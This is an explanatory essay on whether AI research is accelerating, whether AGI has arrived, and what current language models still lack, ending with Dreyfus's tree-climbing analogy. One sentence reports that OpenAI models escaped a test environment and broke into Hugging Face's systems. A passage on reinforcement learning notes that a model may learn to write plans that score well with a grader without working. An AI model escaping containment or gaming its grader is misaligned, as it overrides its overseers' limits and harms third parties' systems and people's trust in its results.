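Agents that fail at half of their tasks could still speed up a company's research if their successes save more time than their failures waste. Anthropic has set a threshold at which its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this point. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data.

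Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's conclusion that by October, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate applies only to abilities that are easy to measure. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI doing research. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports the same two figures. If normal progress is 1 and the current pace is 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra 1, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8, slightly below Anthropic's threshold. Cotra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, nevertheless reads the report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. The range is wide enough that Anthropic could be on either side of the threshold.

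The evidence for the faster pace is better than the evidence for its cause. METR had test scores for every model Anthropic had built, including three stronger than any public model. The scores began to rise about twice as fast around October 2025. Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models could instead see steady progress with a single jump at Mythos.

METR ruled out greater computing power as the cause of the acceleration. It thinks hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but can't explain why it has lasted. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement from the public report, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate.

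## Has AGI already arrived, or is it the wrong thing to measure against?

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, counts as AGI under some published definitions but not others. People who say AGI has arrived usually mean that models can now attempt a very wide range of tasks. Most critics agree that models can do this, but also want proof of reliability, efficient learning or success in real jobs. Other researchers think this disagreement shows that AGI is a poor target.

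### The case that AGI is already here

Less than a year after ChatGPT came out, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig (2023) argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that AGI had arrived. They count a system as general if it can competently do almost any information task that people can do, describe and grade. Earlier AI systems were narrow by this standard. IBM's Deep Blue only played chess, and MYCIN, a 1970s medical program, only dealt with bacterial infections. An LLM can attempt a task its developers never thought of, because a user can describe it in the prompt. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for "equiantonyms", an invented word for opposites with the same number of letters, such as "love" and "hate".

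They argue that an LLM can be general and still make simple mistakes, and they compare these models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but historians count it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because people could program it to do many kinds of calculation.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also answer several objections:

- Exams are poor evidence of ability. They largely agree, and say that a model that passes a law exam is not fully qualified to be a lawyer.
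- Neural networks lack the explicit symbols and logic that intelligence needs. They reply that a good test of ability should be enough, however the system works. If critics mean that such a network could never pass the test, a network that passes it proves them wrong.
- AGI would have to be conscious. They reply that nobody can measure consciousness in a machine, and that the answer would not change how well it does any task.
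- AGI would threaten people's livelihoods. They think this matters, but that it has no bearing on whether AGI exists.

They are less convincing about reliability. They say that fixing every flaw in these models would mean building a superintelligence, but critics can ask for much less, such as a model that makes no more mistakes than a human bookkeeper, which would not have to be superintelligent. Their criterion also covers only tasks with "quantifiable performance", which leaves out much of the work that is hardest to test, such as deciding which of a client's complaints matters most.

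Agüera y Arcas still holds this view. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser in 2026. He suggests that mastering language makes all the other abilities possible. However, some patients who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. He replies that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in LLMs.

An essay in *Nature* in early 2026 set a higher bar. Its authors were the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. They concluded that "by reasonable standards" some AI systems are already generally intelligent, as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* They look for increasingly demanding evidence instead of one decisive test, according to Johnson of UC San Diego, where three of the four work:

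1. The first level, named after the Turing test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
2. The expert level requires gold medals in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
3. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

The essay says leading models have reached the first two levels. It does not require the third for AGI, because few people reach it and we don't doubt that the rest have general intelligence. It also treats many features of human thinking as inessential. The Riemann proof that followed in November may be evidence that models have reached the third level, though Claude's share of the work is unclear.

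Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the best-known claim that AGI has arrived at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. But he left others to decide whether Astra qualifies. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes a more cautious version, in which people will look back and say AGI was created "about this time", perhaps with this model.

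The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) sets Brockman's remark that AGI has arrived beside OpenAI's definition of AGI, "generally smarter than humans". Before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman described a looser test: whether a system can learn from a user and adapt to their needs. He called AGI "this blurry thing" and said that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise.

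The interviewer asked whether AGI would need continual learning, meaning lasting learning from experience after training ends. Brockman replied that it doesn't matter whether a system stores what it learns in its parameters or in written notes, and that notes have worked surprisingly well. Hendrycks and colleagues count such notes as a workaround for missing memory. This disagreement is partly about definitions and partly about facts. A company could test the factual part by giving a model and a new employee the same job for six months, letting the model keep notes, and seeing which improved more.

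Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, also said in September that AGI had arrived with Astra. But he had already said "I think we've achieved AGI" in March, according to Fortune (2026). His interviewer had defined AGI as AI that could start a technology company and build it to a $1 billion value, and Huang added that the company need not keep that value. By that definition, AGI could not have arrived in September if it already existed in March. Astra was trained on Nvidia's chips, and Fortune (2026) reports that Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. An incentive wouldn't make the claim false, but nobody can check the claim because Huang gave no definition in September.

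### What the critics dispute

The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", and thinks the evidence doesn't yet meet that definition. Astra's results on the foundation's games cover only a small part of "any skill". TNW reports that Mike Knoop, one of the foundation's founders, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". This dispute is factual, because broader tests could change his mind. It would be unfair to accuse the foundation of raising its standard after the fact, since it warned when it released the games that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

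Marcus makes factual objections too. On launch day, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He said the key question was how robust its abilities are. He was pleased that Astra had written itself compact symbolic descriptions of the games, because he has long argued that AI needs such symbols. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could cite the same result for their view that neural networks can learn symbolic representations by themselves. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about Astra's design to settle which view the result supports.

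Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage also made a list of ten tasks for a bet in 2024. Three days after Astra's launch, Marcus estimated that it might meet one or two of them, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses him of moving the goalposts, because he had helped develop Hendrycks and colleagues' definition and several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence. That is a fair criticism of the list, but it doesn't show that Astra meets the earlier definition, on which it has no published score.

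Replying to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, Marcus (2023) recalled in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky apparently once thought a single summer would be enough to solve computer vision. Failed forecasts like this are a good reason to distrust predictions, but they are much weaker evidence against a claim about what existing models can already do.

The *Nature* essay drew several replies. *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, argues that the essay confuses high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. Researchers can test this objection by giving models unfamiliar work outside benchmarks. The article's subtitle, "Statistical approximation ≠ general intelligence", raises a different objection, about how models work. If its authors would refuse to call any statistical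 system intelligent, however well it performed, no test of ability could answer that objection.

*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the essay slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". A ten-year-old has general intelligence but could not do most adults' jobs, so an AI system with the same abilities would support the essay's main claim but fall far short of the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

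Even the people who popularised the term disagree with each other. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and would learn and reason much better. A model could do every human job and still fail this standard, because it requires efficiency. Ben Goertzel says that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. A system that did most of what experts do, but faster, would meet some definitions of AGI, but Goertzel was describing only his own use of Astra.

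### One model under three definitions

Suppose everyone accepts these facts about GPT-6 Astra. It can attempt almost any task a user describes in words, and it learns unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the human baseline. OpenAI measured its score on OSWorld 2.0's computer tasks at 72.6%. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did not meet the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

| Definition | What it requires | Is GPT-6 Astra AGI? |
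|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Competence at almost any information task that people can describe and mark | Yes |
| ARC Prize | Learning any skill a person can, as efficiently | Not shown |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Beating a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at limited cost | No |

The "yes" requires little of Astra, because Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought the models of 2023 already qualified. The "no" is also fairly safe, because one clear failure in any occupation rules a model out, and Epoch AI's standard for its own staff is probably lower than the 90th percentile of the profession. ARC Prize's definition is the only one of the three under which new test results on Astra could easily change the answer.

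### Is AGI the wrong target?

Sam Altman of OpenAI has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age, but has also said it is "sort of" here. Several researchers have argued more carefully against using AGI as a target.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no threshold of ability would have sudden effects on the world. They contrast AGI with nuclear weapons. The first atomic explosion left no doubt that the bomb worked, whereas a company's announcement that it has built AGI would give businesses and governments nothing definite to act on. Even a very capable system would change the economy slowly, because organisations would have to build products around it and reorganise their work. A hospital, for example, would have to connect the system to its records, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

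This is a strong argument about economic effects but a weaker one about harm. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and they didn't need businesses to adopt them first. But that incident doesn't show that AGI is the right threshold either, because it depended on the models' hacking skill, which developers can measure separately.

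In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell (2024) questions the idea of intelligence behind the term "AGI". Many AI researchers treat intelligence as a general capacity to achieve goals, which a machine could have without a body. Many scientists who study people and animals doubt that thinking can be separated so easily from bodies, emotions and social life. If they are right, "human-level" may not describe a single point that a machine could reach.

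In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) focus more on how the goal affects the field. They argue that a shared word makes people think they agree on a goal when they don't, and that a vague goal encourages bad science because it is hard to say what result would count against a claim. They recommend more specific and more varied goals, chosen by a wider range of people. Huang's announcements in March and September illustrate the problem, since he used the same word both times with no sign that he meant the same thing.

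People who keep the term reply that forecasts and policies need a threshold. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that 100 experts would probably give 100 different definitions, but think AGI is important because people use it to set goals, make predictions and discuss risks. They define levels of performance, which avoids some of the argument about whether a system is AGI. A model can be general at a low level and still far from expert. Both Agüera y Arcas and many of his critics believe something close to this about LLMs.

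Forecasters do need a condition that decides who was right. If someone had predicted in 2020 that AGI would arrive in 2026, Brockman could call the prediction correct and Marcus could call it wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition avoids most of this disagreement by specifying the occupations, the standard and the cost. Those details determine whether the forecast was right, and "AGI" is only a short name for them.

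Policies can often use thresholds narrower than AGI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's "critical" level for cybersecurity, which means it might find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had slowed the release to do more safety tests because it thought Astra could reach this level, and it limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. It could do both without deciding whether Astra was AGI. A broad threshold is more useful for questions that depend on the range of a model's abilities, such as whether people who lose one kind of office job to AI could still find another.

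## What do current models still lack, and would more of the same supply it?

LLMs most clearly lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends. They also need far more training data than people do, make too many mistakes in long, messy tasks, learn about the physical world mostly indirectly, and are hard to train for work that only an expert can judge. More computation and training have already reduced some of these weaknesses. Researchers disagree about whether the same methods can remove the rest.

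### Learning that lasts

An LLM's parameters normally stop changing when its developer releases it, so a user who corrects a chatbot's mistake doesn't change the network. Developers could keep training a released model, but they would risk catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old knowledge. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, according to *Teaching AI to learn* on the AI news site Transformer, and it still happens in large ones.

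Training an LLM on one subject can damage what it has learned about another, because each of its billions of parameters helps with many subjects. Suppose a network with a single parameter, w, predicts the price of fruit as w × weight. Training it on apples at £2 a kilo sets w to 2. If its developer then trains it only on cherries at £8 a kilo, w moves to 8 and the network gets the price of apples wrong.

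IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* sorts the remedies into three families. Each would affect the fruit network differently:

- Replay mixes old data with the new. With equal amounts of apple and cherry data, w would settle at about 5, which is wrong for both. Replay therefore works only if the network has enough room for both lessons.
- Regularization limits changes to parameters that matter for earlier tasks. This protects the apple price but makes the cherry price harder to learn.
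- Dynamic architectures add capacity, such as a second parameter for cherries. The network then has to work out which parameter to use.

Companies mostly work around the problem instead. With retrieval, software searches a database and adds relevant passages to the model's input. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), developers leave the original parameters alone and train a small set of extra ones. Transformer compares LoRA to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which can change a few recipes but not turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

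The third workaround is a longer input. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, has argued since June 2025 that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck, but his *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* also gives the opposing case. People often say new employees take six months to become productive, so a model might not need to change its parameters if those six months fitted into its input. If an employee reads, hears and writes 30,000 words a day, 125 working days come to 3.75 million words, or about 5 million tokens. Several models accept 1 to 2 million tokens, so six months of text is not far beyond current limits, although screen recordings would take up much more space.

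A model can have the text available without having learned from it, however. Patel wrote in Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that he had probably spent over a hundred hours building small LLM tools for editing his show, and that it was hard to get normal, humanlike labour out of the models. But GPT-6 Astra did far better at ARC's games when the harness preserved its reasoning between moves. This shows that stored text can supply memory within a game, though nobody has shown that it can replace months of practice in a job.

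Some researchers are trying to change the network itself. Google's Titans design adds a small memory module that updates its own parameters when the input is surprising, while the main model stays fixed. Its successor, Hope, has parts that change at different speeds, so that fast parts can absorb new information and slow ones preserve old knowledge. In Google's tests, Hope predicted text better than a standard transformer and several other designs. But it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, compared with an estimated trillion for Gemini 3 Pro, and the tests did not cover learning new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method was not a breakthrough and probably made the model "forget a little bit less".

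Companies also have reasons to keep parameters fixed. A model that changed with every conversation might fail safety tests it had already passed, and malicious users could teach it to misbehave. Gabe Goodhart of IBM says that customers trust a fixed model because if it worked yesterday, it should work today. A reader replying to Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten adds that each business would need its own version, which would have to start again whenever the developer released a better model. Products therefore lack continual learning partly because of cost and caution. Even so, companies could not simply switch it on, because catastrophic forgetting is still unsolved in models this large.

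### Learning from less data

People learn language from far less text than an LLM does. Someone who takes in 30,000 words a day for 20 years gets about 220 million words, or roughly 290 million tokens. Chinchilla, a model from 2022, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 4,800 times as many. Patel estimates that current models are a millionth as efficient as a person during training, a much larger gap than this comparison suggests. The comparison also covers only text and ignores everything a child sees and touches.

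Reinforcement learning is wasteful for a different reason. A model may write 100,000 tokens while working on a problem and then learn only whether the answer was right. That result carries at most one bit of information. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, the average is 0.08 bits per attempt, because the result is nearly always the expected failure. A student who fails can often see which step went wrong and learn much more from a single attempt.

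Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, reports that Toby Ord used OpenAI's published charts to estimate that developers would need about a million times more reinforcement-learning computation for an improvement comparable to a new GPT generation. That estimate applied to the methods of 2025, and models have improved greatly since then. A millionfold increase in computation is implausible over so short a period, so developers must have found more efficient methods or other sources of improvement. Ord's estimate is still a good reason not to assume that reinforcement learning improves models as predictably as text prediction does.

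Developers can answer that inefficient training matters little if they pay for it only once and spread the cost over billions of user sessions. Users care about how quickly the model learns within a session. The evidence supports the developers here, at least in games, where Astra usually needed fewer actions than the human baseline. But learning within a session only helps with knowledge that fits into that session. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Astra's results are evidence against this in one setting, but a hospital that wanted a model to learn its procedures from ten cases would still have reason to doubt that it could.

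### Mistakes over many steps

An LLM's output becomes part of its input, so an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing a 100-step task is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps, the chance is about 0.004%. In 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this kind of calculation to argue that text-predicting models could not become reliable without a major redesign.

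The calculation changes if the model can notice a mistake and repeat the step. Let c be the share of mistakes it catches. If it repeats a step until it finds no mistake, and never rejects a correct step, the chance that the step ends up right is:

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01 × (1 − c))

| Share of mistakes caught | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Chance of finishing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
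| 50% | 60% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Catching nine mistakes out of ten therefore helps about as much as making a tenth as many. This explains why agents do much better when software can check their work. A failed test shows that something is wrong, whereas a wrong assumption about what a client wants may go unnoticed until the end. A model checking its own work may also repeat the misunderstanding that caused the mistake, which would make c, the share of mistakes caught, low where it matters.

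METR's results show that a model's chance of making a fatal mistake is not the same in every minute of a task. If it were, the model's 80% time horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, that would be 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27. A fixed rate also underestimates success on long tasks. It predicts 25% success on tasks twice as long as the 50% horizon, while METR's fitted curve gives about 40%. The likely reasons are that some tasks are much harder for the model than others of the same length, and that it corrects some of its own mistakes.

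Repeated tests show how much inconsistency is left. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in AA-AnalystAgent correctly on all five attempts. That score alone is compatible with two different patterns. If every question were equally hard, the model would have a 91% chance of success on each attempt. If instead it always got the same 62.5% of the questions right and the rest wrong, it would be perfectly predictable, and a company could give it the first group and keep the rest for people.

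### The physical world

Text leaves out much ordinary knowledge because writers assume readers have it. A story about someone carrying soup upstairs rarely mentions keeping the bowl level. AAAI (2025), a panel report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues that an agent can get this common sense only by interacting with the world. It also says that systems that only observe typically learn which things occur together, not which causes which. For example, umbrellas and rain often appear together, but someone who opens an umbrella on a dry day will find that it doesn't cause rain.

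LLM agents act and see the results when they edit files or play games, so this criticism no longer applies to all their training. It applies much more strongly to physical work. Patel points out that people need very little training to do useful work by remotely controlling existing robots. If so, the robots are good enough, and the missing part is a system that can learn to control them. Without such a system, companies have to visit many homes to collect examples of folding laundry and picking up dishes.

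One alternative is to train robots in simulated worlds, where a fall does no damage and a computer can run thousands of attempts at once. The simulation has to be realistic enough for the skill to carry over, and the panel asks whether simulated agents are "doomed to succeed". The panel sees no fundamental obstacle to robots with human-level abilities. Definitions of AGI that cover only office work don't require such robots, but an architect or a production engineer still has to know what will fit, bend or fall over.

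### Judgement without an automatic check

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and software can't supply one for work such as a marketing plan. Developers can pay experts to compare answers or train a second model to imitate the experts, but the model being trained may then learn to write plans that score well without working. Waiting for sales figures would take months, and it would be hard to tell how much the plan affected them.

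Patel suggests that, for models to learn a task quickly, it must have a clear result and also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can practise it at once under identical conditions. He was trying to explain why models had been slow to learn to use a computer through its screen, even though it is easy to check whether someone has ordered the right item. A developer can give a thousand agents the same faulty program, but an online shop will block a thousand agents sent to it. Companies therefore build imitation versions of popular websites, which takes a lot of work. Astra's score on OSWorld 2.0 suggests that companies can overcome this obstacle when a task is common enough to justify the work.

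Many parts of a job are too uncommon to justify training a model for each one. At a dinner Patel attended, a biologist said that she had to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that developers could easily train a model for it. Patel argues that nobody would pay for a separate training run for each task that a new colleague learns from a few comments, because every laboratory prepares its slides differently and has hundreds of other small tasks.

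AI companies are betting that practice on millions of checkable tasks will teach models skills that carry over to other work, such as persisting with an open-ended project despite errors and ambiguity. The results so far are mixed. Models did badly on METR's two open-ended tasks, but they can work for hours on software they were not specifically trained on.

### Why some researchers want a different method

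LeCun wants systems that learn more like children. A March 2026 paper by Emmanuel Dupoux, LeCun and Jitendra Malik, described in The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, divides learning into two modes. System A learns by observing and predicting, as LLMs do. It handles large amounts of data well but is cut off from action. System B learns by acting, which ties it to real consequences but takes a huge number of attempts. In animals the two help each other, because seeing well makes it easier to learn to move, and moving produces useful things to see. The paper proposes a third part, System M, to decide what to learn and when to switch modes. Engineers make those decisions now.

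Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects to imitation as a starting point. In his view, a model trained to predict text learns what a person would say, while an animal learns what will happen when it acts and keeps learning all its life. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming partly addresses his objection, because the model pursues a goal and finds out whether it succeeded, but the model stops learning this way before release. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, goes further and argues that more training cannot turn an imitator into a continual learner.

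Marcus expects AGI to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In 2025, 61.8% of the researchers who gave AAAI an estimate thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. Claude's use of Lean, a symbolic system, in the Riemann proof partly fits this view. It also shows that developers can add symbolic tools to an LLM without replacing it.

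François Chollet long regarded LLMs as a distraction from AGI, but he has changed his position as models have improved. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper from his foundation accepts that reasoning models can automate some fields. His remaining objection is mainly about efficiency. His company, Ndea, is trying to combine neural networks with a search for short programs that explain a few examples.

Patel thinks the way AI companies train LLMs reveals a weakness in the models. The companies pay experts to build mock versions of Excel and web browsers where models can practise particular skills. He argues that this is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. The argument is too strict, because a company might train common skills in advance to avoid the higher cost of having every copy learn them separately, as Patel acknowledges, or to earn income while it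 works on continual learning. But he is right that needing so much practice is evidence that models don't yet learn like people.

He expected continual learning to arrive gradually, as learning from examples in the prompt did after GPT-3, and thought in December 2025 that reaching human level might take another five to ten years. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, is also between the two camps. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away and that the problems were "tractable, but they're still difficult". He has also said that solving continual learning would take "three or four or five" big papers.

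### Why a missing method might not mean a long wait

Researchers at the AI companies often point out that more training has overcome past obstacles. For decades, separate research groups worked on translation, summarising and answering questions, and then LLMs learned all three from the same text. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be another problem "that is not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In the middle of that year, Patel was still describing continual learning as the next breakthrough, and Douglas's prediction now looks unlikely to come true.

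Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks that larger systems with more context will become indistinguishable from human learners, even without a breakthrough. Like Brockman's claim about written notes, this can be tested only over months of real work, because looking things up is a good substitute for practice in some jobs but not others.

A commenter on Patel's December essay suggests that a group of models could learn even if no single one does. Thousands of copies might work in different companies, notice which skills they lack, and build the training tasks for their next version. Even if they needed 1,000 times as much experience as a person, they could learn a job sooner because they would collect it in parallel. The commenter concedes that this wouldn't work for winning a war, because the copies couldn't be sent to fight in 1,000 separate wars.

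The same comment argues that AI could speed up research on a new method, turning the remaining 5 to 15 years into 1 to 3. That would take a fivefold acceleration, much more than anyone has measured so far. METR's estimate for Anthropic was about twofold. Patel doubts that models without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that has defeated people for most of a century. But a model could help invent a learning method that it does not use itself, just as Claude contributed crucial steps to the Riemann proof without continual learning.

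Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that LLMs will never become AGI, and asks in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* how long a replacement would take. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb under which the longer something has lasted, the longer we should expect it to continue. If a years have passed since the last advance of a certain size, the chance that the next one takes more than t years is:

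a / (a + t)

The transformer appeared in 2017, nine years before he wrote, so the chance of waiting more than nine further years for an equally important advance is 9/18, or 50%. The chance of waiting more than three is 9/12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of such an advance within three years. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the same calculation gives a 25% chance within about five years.

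The formula also gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized advance takes more than 27 years, which Alexander doesn't mention. The starting date matters even more. Catastrophic forgetting has been an open problem for over 35 years. If we count from its discovery, the formula gives a 25% chance of a solution within about 12 years and a 50% chance within 35. The next big advance also may not supply the missing ability. If half of such advances would, the chance of getting a suitable one within three years would be closer to one in eight.

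Alexander's other arguments don't depend on the formula. The number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate, which should bring the next advance sooner. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but he says most of that time was spent scaling up. Companies now have the computers to test a new design at full size almost immediately. He also thinks companies have little reason to risk new designs while LLMs keep improving. If progress stopped, they would try the many proposals they already have.

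These are good reasons to reject the step from "LLMs are not enough" to "AGI is a long way off", but they don't show that any of the existing proposals will work. Hope would have to grow by a factor of nearly 800 to match the estimated size of Gemini 3 Pro, and promising small designs often lose their advantage as they grow. A comment on Byrnes's *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* argues instead that the success of LLMs is the main reason to expect AGI soon, so someone who thinks they will fail has no compelling reason to expect a much better method within five or ten years. Neuroscientists have been studying the brain for much longer than that. The disagreement is about whether the researchers and computers that LLMs attracted would be just as useful for something else. The computers probably would be, but expertise in LLMs might transfer less well.

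### What the 2025 AAAI survey shows

Critics often cite a survey that accompanied the AAAI panel report of March 2025, in which 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* overstates this result, since a method that is insufficient by itself can still be part of the solution.

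Of the survey's 475 respondents, about 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, about 20% were students, and 53% were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other systems with bodies, so the 76% figure may be based on answers from far fewer than 475 people. Most respondents were AI specialists, but academics seldom have access to companies' unreleased models, and company researchers have a financial interest in optimism.

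The phrase "current AI approaches" is also ambiguous, since it could mean larger networks with more text, or everything researchers were doing in early 2025, including the first reasoning models. Companies have already moved beyond the narrower meaning by combining text prediction with reinforcement learning in thousands of practice environments, more computation per answer, and software that gives models tools and stored notes. If this mixture led to AGI, the 76% could still say that scaling alone had not been enough. But under the broader meaning they would be wrong, because much of the work since then has been scaling of the same approaches.

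The panel named more specific weaknesses, which are easier to check. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists long-term planning, continual learning, memory for particular events, causal reasoning and interaction with the real world. Judging by the length of the software tasks models can complete, planning has improved a great deal since March 2025, but continual learning has not improved nearly as clearly.

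### Which claimed limits have models passed?

| Claimed limit | Later evidence | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs cannot solve unfamiliar puzzles | OpenAI's o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024; GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline in new games in September 2026 | Passed for puzzles and games |
| Longer written reasoning will not solve mathematics | Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 | Mostly passed |
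| Multiplying mistakes rule out long tasks | Time horizons reached about 12 hours with a model of February 2026 and at least 16 by May | Passed for well-specified software tasks |
| Models fail outside the environments they practised in | Astra learned new games, but no model met Epoch AI's standard for its own staff in 2026 | Partly holds |
| Models cannot judge work that has no automatic check | Models did badly on both of METR's open-ended tasks in November 2026 | Holds on limited evidence |
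| Models need far more training data than people | Quick learning within a session has improved, but training still takes enormous amounts of data | Holds for training |
| Models do not keep learning after release | Companies still rely mainly on notes, retrieval and separate training runs | Holds |
| Models cannot learn physical work as people do | Robots still needed examples from many homes in December 2025 | Holds on older evidence |

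The second and fourth claims come from *A Bear Case*, a set of predictions from 2025. It mostly expected models to beat the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of that year, but doubted that reasoning with millions of tokens would solve mathematics. Models beat the benchmark's hardest tier, which Epoch AI added after the prediction, in September 2026, and the Riemann proof followed two months later. So the prediction was too pessimistic about progress after the benchmark.

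*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* makes the much stronger claim that LLMs have made no progress at all on planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization or reliability. This is wrong about at least planning, generalization and reliability. All three remain unsolved, but a model that can finish half of METR's 16-hour tasks is far better than GPT-4 at planning and recovering from mistakes.

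Models have also overcome limits without becoming as useful as optimists expected. Patel says that if someone had shown him Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all office work. Researchers had thought that general understanding, learning from a few examples and reasoning might be enough, but models gained all three and still cannot do most jobs. He expects that by 2030 models will be much better at continual learning but will still be held back by some obstacle that nobody has identified yet.

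## Does early success show that a method will reach its goal?

Early success doesn't show that a method will reach its goal, because a method that is bound to fail may start just as well. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, compared AI researchers to a man who climbs a tree and claims progress toward the moon. Critics now make the same comparison about LLMs. The comparison is a good warning against overconfidence, but it can't show that a particular method will fail. Dreyfus tried to show that separately, and his forecast for digital computers was wrong.

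### Where the tree and the monkey come from

Dreyfus was answering AI researchers who held the continuum assumption, the belief that their programs and human intelligence lay on one connected scale, so that any improvement moved toward the goal. Paul Armer, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, called thinking an "n-dimensional continuum", meaning that intelligence varies in many separate respects. A machine can be ahead of people in arithmetic but behind them in conversation.

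Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman took up Armer's idea in *Computers and Thought* (1963), a collection of early AI papers. They placed existing programs at the low end of the continuum and human intelligence at a milestone further along. They saw no reason to think that machines would never reach that milestone, because nobody had demonstrated "an insurmountable hurdle along the continuum". This goes further than Armer's phrase, because if intelligence has many dimensions, a program can keep improving in one without improving in the others.

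Feigenbaum and Feldman defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon. His example of the mistake was a program that answered questions about baseball in a very small vocabulary. Feigenbaum and Feldman's collection described the program as an "important initial step" toward discovering how comprehension works.

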